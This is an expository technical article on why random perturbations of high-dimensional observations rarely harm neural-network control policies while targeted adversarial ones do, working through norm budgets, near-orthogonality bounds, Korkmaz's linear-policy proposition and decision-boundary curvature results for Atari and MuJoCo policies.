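# Random and adversarial perturbations of neural network control policies in high-dimensional spaces

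## Policies, observations and the size of a perturbation

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to increase them. The program is now usually a neural network, which turns a list of numbers (the pixels of a game screen, the joint angles of a robot) into an action. Such networks can be very sensitive to small changes in their input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this problem in image classifiers in 2013, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found it in networks trained to play Atari games. A change too small for a person to notice could badly damage the play if it was computed to mislead the network. Random changes of the same size usually do much less damage.

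### The decision process and the policy

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. One run from start to finish, such as a game of Pong, is an episode. The return is the discounted sum of an episode's rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Training typically uses this discounted sum, while test scores are mostly plain sums. Huang and colleagues, for example, averaged undiscounted scores over ten episodes.

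A policy is a function from an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and the network gives each one a score. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to output the Q-value of each action, which is the discounted reward expected from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The policy then takes the action with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring action changes. A perturbation that does not move the input across this boundary leaves the action, and therefore that step of the game, unchanged.

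For a simulated robot, the network directly computes a vector of real numbers that drives the joints, rather than choosing from a list of actions. Networks trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for these robots, output the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the robot can execute that mean at test time. Almost any perturbation of the observation shifts the action a little. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, one can therefore only bound how far a continuous policy's action moves, whereas for a DQN one can sometimes prove that no perturbation within a limit changes the action.

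### What an observation perturbation leaves alone

The state is what is true in the environment, and the observation is the list of n numbers that the policy receives. An observation perturbation changes only this list. If x is the clean observation and η the perturbation, the policy acts on x + η, while the environment's next state depends on the true state s and the resulting action. (Many papers write s for both the state and the clean observation.) Zhang and colleagues call a decision process with such perturbations a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Their first example is a car with a faulty GPS reading. The error does not move the car, but the policy may plan a route from the wrong position and drive the car into a wall. In an example from Pong by Huang and colleagues, the most harmful change to the screen under one kind of size limit was a fake ball drawn lower than the real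 one. The real ball stayed on its path, and the paddle missed it.

A perturbed observation can therefore do harm only through the action. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) describe this by noting that perturbing the observation with a rule h has the same effect as replacing the policy π with a policy π_h, where π_h(· | s) = π(· | h(s)).

Perturbing the action is a separate problem from perturbing the observation, because the disturbance comes after the network. A small amount added to the command that the policy sends to a joint, for instance, changes the action by no more than that amount, whereas the network may magnify a perturbation of the observation. Changes to the environment's physics, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor, are a third problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang,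 Chen and colleagues, 2021) warns that "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to robustness against these physical changes.

Random sensor noise also fits an older model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The 2021 paper shows that any fixed adversary fits this model too. But the older model does not cover the worst case over all perturbations within a limit, so the 2020 paper introduced the new model.

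### Norms, budgets and the example inputs

We can measure the size of a perturbation η by its l2 norm or its l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single input. The budget ε limits the norm of the perturbation at each step of the episode separately. An l2 budget confines x + η to a ball of radius ε around x. An l-infinity budget confines it to a box that extends ε in both directions along each coordinate. The corners of the box are ε√n from x, which is much farther than ε when the number of inputs n is large.

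For Atari games, n is usually 28,224, because the observation combines the last four frames, each converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every number by 0.001 therefore has length 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168. Huang and colleagues used this relation to match limits across norms. They limited perturbations to ε in the l-infinity norm, ε√n in the l2 norm, and εn in the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. At ε = 0.001, the l1 limit is about 28, enough to turn about 28 input numbers from black to white. The same ε can therefore permit an invisible change across the whole screen under the l-infinity norm, or a few conspicuous dots under the l1 norm.

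The robots come from the physics simulator MuJoCo and have far fewer inputs. Hopper, a single hopping leg, has 11. Walker (Walker2d), which has two legs, and HalfCheetah, a flat running figure, have 17 each. Ant, which has four legs, has 111. Their budgets apply to normalised readings, so a budget of 0.075 is not an angle or a speed in physical units, and comparing it with a pixel budget does not show which test is harsher.

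### Kinds of random perturbation

A random perturbation takes no account of the policy. Tests use several recipes, and these differ in length even where they share a budget.

- Gaussian noise draws each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its length is close to σ√n when n is large. It has no ceiling: among 28,224 entries the largest is typically a little over 4σ, so an experimenter with an l-infinity budget must clip the noise or shrink it.
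- Uniform noise in a box draws each entry evenly between −ε and ε. The random attack in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues is of this sort.
- Random signs set each entry to +ε or −ε by the toss of a coin.
- A random direction of fixed length starts from a Gaussian vector g and rescales it to the length wanted, which makes every direction equally likely.

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, defines a high-sensitivity direction as one where a small shift greatly lowers the expected return, while an equally long shift in a random direction leaves the return about the same. The definition uses return because reinforcement learning has no labels for the correct action, and a shift that changes the action might do no harm or might even help.

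Sign noise is about √3, or 1.73, times as long as uniform noise, whatever the number of inputs n. An entry drawn evenly from −ε to ε has an average square of ε²/3, so uniform noise with n entries has a length of about ε√(n/3). With random signs every square equals ε², so the length is exactly ε√n. The length of uniform noise varies less from draw to draw as n grows. It varies by about 13 per cent with Hopper's 11 inputs and by roughly a quarter of one per cent with 28,224 inputs.

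| Input | Numbers (n) | l-infinity budget ε | Length of sign noise | Typical length of uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (Pong) | 28,224 | 0.0002 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 1.58 | 0.91 |

The budgets in the table are ones that Sun and colleagues used; the lengths follow from them by arithmetic.

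The factor matters because the simplest targeted attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Unless some gradient entries are exactly zero, its perturbation is at a corner of the box and has the same l2 length as sign noise. A test that compares the attack with uniform noise at the same ε therefore gives the attack a perturbation 73 per cent longer. Scaling the uniform noise by √3 makes the lengths equal but pushes about 42 per cent of its entries outside the box. Sign noise avoids this problem because it matches the attack in both norms. Another solution is to compare perturbations of equal l2 length, as Korkmaz does with Gaussian noise.

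### Access to the policy and the impact score

Adding random noise requires no access to the network, whereas computing a gradient requires knowledge of it. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the network's architecture and weights but may lack other information. The adversary of Sun and colleagues, for example, has the policy but not the environment's transition rule. In a black-box attack, the adversary does not have the weights. Huang and colleagues tested an adversary that trains its own policy on the same game, computes perturbations for that policy, and applies them to the target. In one variant, the adversary knew the target's training algorithm, settings and architecture, but not its random starting weights. In the other, it did not know the algorithm or settings either. Zhang and colleagues (in 2021) did not train a substitute policy. They ran the target policy as if it were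 part of the environment and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to find perturbations that lower the reward.

Raw scores are hard to compare between games, since a good score is 21 in Pong and tens of thousands in RoadRunner. Korkmaz therefore reports a normalised impact:

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − worst score)

The clean score is the trained policy's score without perturbation, which may be lower than the best possible score. The worst score is the policy's score when it takes the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means the perturbation causes no loss, and an impact of 1 means it lowers the score to the worst score. In Pong, with a clean score of 21 and a worst score of −21, a perturbed score of 0 gives an impact of 0.5. Impact can be slightly negative because scores vary between episodes, and a run with noise sometimes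 scores slightly higher than the clean one. Several of the Atari averages in Sun and colleagues' experiments were slightly negative.

### The same budget with opposite results

Sun and colleagues tested a DQN policy on Pong, limiting both random noise and adversarial attacks to an l-infinity budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one step on a 256-level grey scale. The policy scored 21 under random noise, winning every point as it did with a clean screen, and −21 under the strongest attack in the comparison, losing every point. No perturbation within this budget is more than about 1.7 times as long as typical uniform noise, and Korkmaz found a wide gap in Pong and other games even when the Gaussian noise had the same l2 length as the attack, so length cannot be the main reason. The two perturbations differ chiefly in direction, so an explanation has to start with how a random direction in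 the 28,224-dimensional observation space is oriented relative to the few directions that would change the policy's choice.

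## Why a random direction rarely changes a decision: the argument for a linear policy

A linear policy has a vector w_a of n weights for each action a, with one weight for each entry of the observation x. It scores the action by the inner product ⟨w_a, x⟩, which is the sum of each weight times the matching entry, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a perturbation η to x changes the score of a by ⟨w_a, η⟩, whatever x is. This change equals the length of w_a times the length of η times the cosine of the angle between them, so two perturbations of equal length can affect the score differently only if they make different angles with w_a.

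### How close to a right angle

Let v be a fixed unit vector, such as w_a scaled to length 1, and let u be a unit vector whose direction is uniformly random. Their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Since u favours no direction, we can rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis, which makes ⟨u, v⟩ the first entry of u. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) finds the typical size of this entry by symmetry. The squares of the n entries add to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The inner product is therefore typically about 1/√n in size.

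An average of 1/n still leaves room for an occasional large value, so we also need a bound on how often one occurs. Consider the cap of the sphere where the first entry of u is at least τ. The cap's share of the sphere's surface equals the share of the unit ball's volume that lies in the cone-like sector joining the cap to the centre. If τ is at most 1/√2, that sector fits inside a smaller ball with centre τv and radius √(1 − τ²). The origin lies in this ball because its distance from τv is only τ, and a point u of the cap lies in it because its squared distance from τv is 1 − 2τu₁ + τ², which is at most 1 − τ². Volume in n dimensions scales with the nth power of the radius, so the smaller ball has (1 − τ²)^(n/2) times the volume of the unit ball, and this is at most exp(−nτ²/2). Counting the opposite cap as well gives

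P(|⟨u, v⟩| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−nτ²/2).

A different enclosing ball gives the same bound for larger τ. Andrews (2010) gets a bound of the same form in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* by integrating over slices of the sphere.

| Input | n | Typical size of ⟨u, v⟩ (1/√n) | Angle at that size | Chance of a size above 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.30 | 72° | 43% |
| Walker, HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.24 | 76° | 32% |
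| Ant | 111 | 0.095 | 85° | 0.8% |
| Atari | 28,224 | 0.0060 (1/168) | 89.7° | below 10⁻³⁸² |

The last column uses the exact distribution of u₁ for the robots and the bound for Atari. With 11 inputs, "nearly orthogonal" is a poor description, because about one random direction in ten makes an angle of less than 60° with a given line.

Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, a paper on communication complexity, prove that the inner product has size at least τ with probability at least ¼(1 − τ²)^(n−1). At n = 11, no upper bound on the probability of a size of at least 0.3 can therefore be lower than about 10 per cent (the true figure is 34 per cent). They also prove that the probability of a size below τ is at most 2τ√n. The inner product is therefore seldom much smaller than 1/√n, and is less than a tenth of that in at most a fifth of draws.

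Gaussian noise behaves the same way. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) derives near-orthogonality by writing a random unit vector as a Gaussian vector divided by its length. The length is close to √n, but the Gaussian vector's inner product with a fixed unit vector is normal with standard deviation 1 for any n. So noise with standard deviation σ in every entry typically changes a score by about σ times the length of the weight vector, however many inputs there are.

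### Several directions at once

For a policy with many actions, more than one direction matters. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound. For K fixed unit vectors, the chance that u has an inner product of size τ or more with any of them is therefore at most 2K exp(−nτ²/2). *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) uses this kind of sum to estimate how many random vectors can be nearly orthogonal to one another.

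The threshold τ grows slowly with the number of directions K, because it depends on K only through a logarithm. To keep the failure chance below one in a thousand, τ must be √(2 ln(2000K)/n). At n = 28,224, that is 0.027 for 18 directions and 0.039 for a million. For 18 directions, τ rises to 0.43 at n = 111 and exceeds 1 at n = 11. The inner product of two unit vectors can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at n = 11.

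If the harmful directions fill an m-dimensional subspace, we need the length of u's projection onto it. We can rotate the coordinates again so that the projection consists of the first m entries of u, whose squares sum to m/n on average. Its length is therefore about √(m/n), and for large m it varies little from draw to draw. For a subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions, the projection is about a tenth as long as the random perturbation itself.

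The same geometry gives the distance to a decision boundary. For a linear policy, the shortest perturbation that brings another action a level with the chosen action a* has length

(difference of the two scores) / ‖w_a* − w_a‖

and points along w_a − w_a*. Along a random direction u the distance is this length divided by |⟨u, v⟩|, where v is the unit vector along w_a − w_a*, so it is longer by a factor of about √n. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general statement for classifiers, which choose a label as a policy chooses an action. They consider semi-random perturbations, for which an adversary picks the worst perturbation inside a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace. The adversary then needs about √(n/m) times the shortest length. With m equal to 1 per cent of n this factor is only 10, so a small part of the space already gives the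 adversary most of the advantage.

Their result is tight when m is large and loose when m = 1. If we allow each of their inequalities a 5 per cent chance of failure, the distance to the boundary along one random direction is between 0.31 and 33 times √n times the shortest distance. This wide range mostly reflects real variation between draws, because the inner product of a single draw can be close to zero, and the boundary is then very far away. They also search both ways along the random line, whereas a sample of noise goes only one way, and for any given rival action, half of all random perturbations widen its gap to the chosen action.

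### Budgets on each input number

The factor √n applies when both perturbations have the same l2 length. Under an l-infinity budget ε, a perturbation raises a linear score with weights w the most when each entry is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of its weight. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁. If the signs of the ±ε entries are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the change in score has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Mathematics of Data Science* proves, bounds the probability of a change of size q or more by 2 exp(−q²/(2ε²‖w‖₂²)).

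The advantage of aligning the signs over choosing them randomly is therefore the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm. This ratio depends on how the policy's weights are distributed, and it reaches its maximum of √n when they all have the same magnitude. For example, a policy with 28,224 weights of 1/168 each has an l2 norm of 1 and an l1 norm of 168. With the Pong budget of 0.0002, aligned signs move the score by 0.034, while random signs typically move it by 0.0002. The chance that random signs achieve a tenth of the aligned change is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

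At the other extreme, a score that depends on one pixel has a ratio of 1. A random sign on that pixel matches the aligned sign half the time and then does the same harm, however many unused pixels the observation contains. Under this kind of budget, random perturbations are much weaker than aligned ones only if the policy draws on many inputs, which a large observation does not guarantee.

### Korkmaz's proposition

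These bounds concern single scores and decisions. Korkmaz links them to the return through her high-sensitivity directions. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some λ > 0, adding λv to the observation at every step makes the expected return much lower, while adding λr leaves it approximately unchanged. Here r = (‖v‖/‖g‖)g is a random vector of the same length as v, and g is a standard Gaussian vector. The definition gives no numerical thresholds for "much lower" or "approximately".

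Her proposition describes a linear policy with such a direction. It relies on the following assumptions, where α, β, c and d are constants that do not depend on n.

- The weight vectors do not point too nearly the same way: ⟨w_a, w_a′⟩ < α · min(‖w_a‖², ‖w_a′‖²) for every pair of actions, with α < 1.
- No weight vector is much longer than another: ‖w_a‖ ≤ β‖w_a′‖ for every pair, with β > 1.
- A set S₁ of states accounts for a significant fraction of the total reward. The best action a* earns a reward of 1 in each of these states, while one particular action b earns 0 in a significant fraction of them.
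- In every state of S₁, the score of a* exceeds the score of each other action by more than c and less than d, with c > 0.

The claim is that w_b, the weight vector of the bad action, is then a high-sensitivity direction.

The first half of the proof shows that a shift along w_b forces action b. Before the shift, no action leads b by d or more, because a* has the highest score and its own lead over b is below d. Adding λw_b to the observation raises the score of b by λ‖w_b‖². It raises the score of any other action by λ⟨w_a, w_b⟩, which is less than λα‖w_b‖². The lead of any action over b after the shift is therefore less than

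d − (1 − α)λ‖w_b‖².

Korkmaz sets λ = 2d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖²), which makes this expression equal to −d. Action b now leads all the others by more than d, so the policy takes it in every state of S₁. An adversary who knows the weights can therefore compute one shift for all of these states before the episode begins.

In the second half, λr replaces λw_b. The vector r has length ‖w_b‖, so the near-orthogonality bound with τ = t/√n gives

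|⟨r, w_a⟩| < t‖w_a‖‖w_b‖/√n

for any one action, except with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/2). Korkmaz replaces ‖w_b‖ with β‖w_a‖, which can only enlarge the right-hand side. The lead of a* over another action a started above c, and the random shift can reduce it by lowering the score of a* and by raising the score of a. After multiplying by λ and using ‖w_a‖² ≤ β²‖w_b‖², each of these two changes is at most 2tdβ³/((1 − α)√n). The remaining lead is therefore greater than

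c − 4tdβ³/((1 − α)√n).

Setting t = c(1 − α)√n/(8dβ³) makes the subtracted term c/2, so the lead stays above c/2 and the policy still takes a*. Since t is proportional to √n, the failure probability 2 exp(−t²/2) shrinks exponentially in n. A union bound over the actions completes the argument.

The proof bounds the lengths of the weight vectors more loosely than necessary. Keeping the product ‖w_a‖‖w_b‖ until λ has been substituted replaces β³ with β. If the longest weight vector is twice as long as the shortest, this makes the exponent in the failure bound 16 times larger.

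The proof also treats the policy as receiving zero reward throughout S₁ once it takes b, although the premise gives zero reward only in a significant fraction of those states. The policy still loses a significant part of its reward, which is enough to meet the definition. The result for random perturbations needs an extra assumption, because the margins hold only inside S₁ and a random shift could change actions elsewhere. The return stays approximately the same only if S₁ supplies nearly all of the reward or similar margins hold in the other states that matter. The proof also takes the visited states as fixed, whereas in a real episode a changed action leads to different states.

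### A worked example

Suppose the weight vectors all have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and c = d/2. We can then take α as close to 0 and β as close to 1 as we like. The shift along w_b has length 2d. It raises the score of b by 2d and leaves the other scores unchanged, so b now has the highest score.

A random shift of length 2d changes each score by 2d times an inner product of two unit vectors. As long as each inner product is smaller than 1/8, each score moves by less than d/4 and the lead of a*, which was above d/2, cannot vanish. The chance that a given weight vector breaks this limit is at most 2 exp(−n/128). (Korkmaz's own choice of t corresponds to a limit of 1/16 and a bound of 2 exp(−n/512). The value 1/8 is the largest that the argument allows.)

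Exceeding 1/8 does not necessarily change the action, because the two scores may move together or the lead may grow. We can also calculate directly how often a rival that trails by exactly d/2 overtakes a*. The difference of two orthogonal unit vectors has length √2, so the rival overtakes a* when the inner product of the random direction with the unit vector along w_a* − w_a is below −1/(4√2), or about −0.18.

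| n | Bound 2 exp(−n/128) | True chance of exceeding 1/8 | Chance that a rival trailing by d/2 overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.84 (no information) | 70% | 29% |
| 17 | 1.75 (no information) | 62% | 24% |
| 111 | 0.84 | 19% | 3% |
| 28,224 | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | below the bound | below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |

The smaller values of n match the sizes of the robots' observations. But the robots' policies do not choose from a list of actions, so these rows describe a hypothetical linear policy with that many inputs. If it has 11 inputs, even random noise of this size is a serious disturbance.

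The length of the shift matters as much as the number of inputs. Korkmaz's shift is twice as long as necessary, since a length of d already forces action b. With a random shift of length d, the rival action overtakes in about 13 per cent of draws at n = 11 and in fewer than one in 10,000 at n = 111. Comparing random and targeted perturbations at the shortest length that lets the attack succeed will therefore show a larger gap than comparing them at a longer one.

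### From one decision to an episode

An episode may contain thousands of decisions, but if the same random vector r is used throughout, the argument for a linear policy needs no adjustment for their number. The proof requires only that r be nearly orthogonal to the weight vectors, which are the same in every state. A single draw of r that meets this condition therefore leaves the decision unchanged in every state in S₁.

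If the noise is new at each step, the union bound must cover the steps too. For K actions and T steps, the chance that any draw exceeds the limit τ for any weight vector is at most 2KT exp(−nτ²/2). This holds even if the steps are not independent. With 18 actions, a million steps, τ = 1/8 and n = 28,224, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

At n = 111, by contrast, a 3 per cent chance of a wrong action per step becomes a chance of about 96 per cent of at least one wrong action over 100 steps, if the noise is independent and a rival action is behind by exactly d/2 at each step. The effect on the return depends on whether the policy can recover from an isolated mistake.

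Fresh noise has an advantage over a fixed r if the harmful directions vary with the observation, as they may in a nonlinear policy. Each draw is independent of the observation it disturbs, so the bound applies at every step. A fixed r loses this independence after the first step because it may have influenced later observations.

### When the premises hold

The exponent depends on the ratio of the smallest lead to the largest. With the sharper treatment of β, the failure bound for each weight vector is

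2 exp(−n c²(1 − α)² / (32 d²β²)).

If c/d shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the observation grew, the exponent would stay the same and extra inputs would add no protection. For 18 orthogonal weight vectors of equal length and n = 28,224, keeping the total failure bound below 1 per cent requires c to be at least about a tenth of d. The proof does not cover closer decisions, and noise may well change some of them. In a DQN with accurate Q-values, the margin is the expected reward lost by taking the second-best action once, so many of those changes would lose little reward.

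The proposition does not require the targeted shift to be small compared with the observation. The shift's length is 2d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖), which is small only if the differences between scores are small relative to the lengths of the weights. Near-orthogonality partly explains why they can be, because the observation itself may be nearly orthogonal to the weight vectors. If the numbers in an Atari observation have a root-mean-square value of 0.3, the observation has a length of about 50. Unit weight vectors in random directions would then produce scores that typically differ by about 0.4, and a shift of length 0.3, or 0.6 per cent of the observation's length, would be enough to close that difference. The Pong attack at a budget of 0.0002 had a length of at most 0.034, roughly a ninth of that shift. The argument for random directions explains why aimed and random perturbations of equal length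 differ in effect, but it does not explain how close a trained policy's decision boundaries lie to its observations.

The remaining premise is that few directions are harmful. In a linear policy, the number of actions limits how many independent harmful directions there are. Only differences between action scores affect the choice, so with K actions, a perturbation does harm only through its component in a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions. For 18 actions and 28,224 inputs, that component is typically about 2.5 per cent of a random perturbation's length. For the same number of actions and 111 inputs, it is 39 per cent, and for 11 inputs the subspace can be the whole space.

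The "few" directions to which a policy is sensitive can still be a very large number. In the worked example at n = 28,224, the union bound stays below 1 until there are about 3 × 10⁹⁵ such directions. But a high-dimensional space has room for even more. According to *Super-Gaussian directions of random vectors* (2015), a sphere in n dimensions holds at most n mutually orthogonal vectors, while the number of mutually almost-orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with n. A nonlinear policy could in principle be sensitive to so many directions that a random direction would often be close to one of them. In the extreme case, a policy that changed its action whenever the observation moved a certain distance in any direction would be exactly as vulnerable to random perturbations as to targeted ones.

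Korkmaz proves her result only for the linear policy. She calls it "plausible" that the same holds for deep networks if they too have only a few special directions, and in experiments on Atari games she found directions that fit the definition. Whether a deep network has only a few special directions near a given observation depends largely on how sharply its decision boundaries curve.

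## What carries over from linear policies to deep networks

A linear policy has the same weight vectors everywhere, so its decision boundaries are flat. A deep network's boundaries can curve, and its gradient, which takes the place of the weight vector, changes from one observation to the next. Whether deep policies behave as Korkmaz expects depends on how close to linear the network is around the observations it receives. Research on image classifiers provides a condition on the boundary's curvature, and theorems on networks with random weights show that near-linearity can arise before any training, but neither directly covers trained policies.

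### How flat the boundary must be

Fawzi and colleagues extend their √(n/m) law for random m-dimensional subspaces from linear classifiers to ones with smooth, nearly flat boundaries. They define the curvature κ of the boundary between two classes using balls that touch the boundary without crossing it. At each boundary point, they find the largest such ball on each side, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit on both sides, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. A boundary that folds around a thin sliver of one class has a high κ even if the sliver's edges are straight, because only small balls fit inside.

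Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest point of the boundary. The theorem requires

κ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ n r),

so the smallest radius must be at least 5ζ(n/m) times r. The factor ζ allows for unlucky draws of the subspace and approaches 1 as m grows. When the condition holds, curvature reduces the lower limit of the linear law by at most 12.5 per cent and raises the upper limit by at most 45 per cent. With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to each pair whose boundary is close enough to matter. Sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it, and linear classifiers have such corners too.

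This condition is much stricter when m is small. With n = 28,224 inputs and a 5 per cent chance of failure for each of the underlying inequalities, setting m to 1 per cent of n gives a ζ of about 1.26, and the smallest radius must be at least 630 times r. For a single random direction (m = 1), ζ is about 1,090 and the radius must be at least 150 million times r. Much of the second figure comes from a loose allowance for unlucky draws, so an exact calculation for a sphere gives a better estimate of how much curvature is allowable for a random direction.

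### When the boundary is a sphere

Suppose that the policy keeps its action inside a sphere of radius R and changes it outside, and that the observation lies inside, at distance r from the surface. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest way out. After a move of length t in the random direction, the squared distance from the centre is (R − r)² + 2(R − r)ct + t². The move reaches the surface when this equals R², which gives

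t² + 2(R − r)ct = 2Rr − r².

If the random direction is exactly orthogonal to the shortest way out, c is 0 and t is √(2Rr − r²), or about √(2R/r) times r. This expression does not include the number of inputs. For R = 100r, the surface is only about 14 times as far away in an orthogonal direction as in the worst one, whereas a flat boundary with Atari-sized inputs is typically 168 times as far away in a random direction. A random direction is still nearly orthogonal to the shortest way out of the sphere, but this no longer protects the policy, because every direction eventually leads out.

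The table gives the distance to the surface, in multiples of r, along a direction that leans towards the nearest point by the typical amount, c = 1/√n.

| Radius of the sphere | 28,224 inputs | 11 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10r | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100r | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000r | 39 | 3.3 |
| 10,000r | 94 | 3.3 |
| 100,000r | 149 | 3.3 |
| Flat boundary | 168 | 3.3 |

With 11 inputs, a sphere of radius 100r is effectively flat. Curvature matters far more with the 28,224 inputs of Atari, where a sphere of radius nr (about 28,000r) puts the boundary at 73 per cent of the distance it would have if it were flat, and smaller spheres put it closer still. The theorem is therefore right that the radius must grow in proportion to nr for a single random direction, but its constant of 150 million could be far smaller.

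Curvature in the opposite direction makes the policy more robust to random noise. Suppose the policy chooses the other action only inside a sphere of radius 100r, and the observation lies outside the sphere at distance r. A line through the observation hits the sphere only if the cosine of its angle with the shortest path to the sphere is at least 0.14 in absolute value. For a random line in an Atari-sized observation space, the probability of this is below 10⁻¹²⁰. Random noise of any length would almost never reach that action, while a targeted perturbation still needs only a length of r.

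A sphere is also an extreme case because it bends equally in every direction. A random direction has a small component along each axis of the boundary, so the distance to the boundary in that direction depends roughly on the average curvature over all axes. Suppose a boundary bends towards the observation with radius 100r along 100 axes and is flat along the other 28,000 or so. Its average curvature is about 1/(28,224r), and a typical random direction reaches it at about 123r, compared with 168r for a flat boundary and 14r for a sphere of radius 100r. κ depends only on the sharpest bend and is at least 1/(100r) in both curved cases. A deep network could therefore fail the theorem's condition by a wide margin and still be robust to noise.

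### Tests on image classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks: the small LeNet on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, first in the whole space and then in a random subspace. They divided the average ratio of the second length to the first by √(n/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement with the law.

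| Network | m/n = 1/4 | m/n = 1/36 | m/n = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Figures after ± are standard deviations. In the last column, the law predicts a ratio of ten, and the measured averages are 10.4 to 11.0. For MNIST, a 1 per cent subspace has only about 8 of the network's 784 dimensions. Even a perfectly flat boundary between two classes would then give an average of about 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so the large spread for MNIST is not a sign of curved boundaries.

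Boundaries that bend towards the image would push the values below 1, and none of the averages is below 1. For example, a spherical boundary of radius 100r would give 0.73 in the last column. But the comparison stops at 1 per cent of the dimensions, where the law is much less sensitive to curvature than it is for a single random direction. A spherical boundary of radius 10,000r would lower the value in the last column by only half a per cent. On an ImageNet network, where √n is about 400, the same boundary would cut the distance along a single random direction to about 30 per cent of the flat prediction. The test therefore supports the law much more strongly for semi-random perturbations than for noise.

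For single directions, the evidence is mostly visual. Fawzi and colleagues considered the curvature κ too hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the decision boundaries. Each slice contained the shortest perturbation and a random direction, and the boundaries looked almost straight except where several classes met. Curvatures estimated from some of these slices satisfied their condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the input dimensions. They also showed one photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F misclassified as an artichoke under each of three perturbations. The worst perturbation in a random 10-dimensional subspace was much less visible than the random noise, which was easy to see.

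A small subspace can contain adversarial perturbations even if it isn't chosen at random. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of randomly shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These combinations formed a subspace with 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, and it contained an invisible perturbation that changed the label.

### Networks with random weights

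Theorems on random networks help explain why the shortest targeted perturbation is so short, which flat boundaries alone do not explain. The theorems apply to a network with a single output f(x), whose sign determines the decision. For a policy with two actions, f would be the difference between the two actions' scores.

If f is linear with random weights, the input is nearly orthogonal to the weight vector, so a step of about ‖x‖/√n against the gradient changes the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) points out that the same argument works for a nonlinear network if its gradient barely changes over the step.

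The simplest nonlinear case has one layer of k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x).

Each wᵢ is a Gaussian weight vector of length about 1, each aᵢ is a random sign, and ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) scales the input to length √n, so that the sizes of the output and the gradient don't grow or shrink with n. The paper proves that the gradient barely changes at distances from the input well below √n, so a single gradient step, whose length doesn't need to grow with n, changes the sign of the output with high probability.

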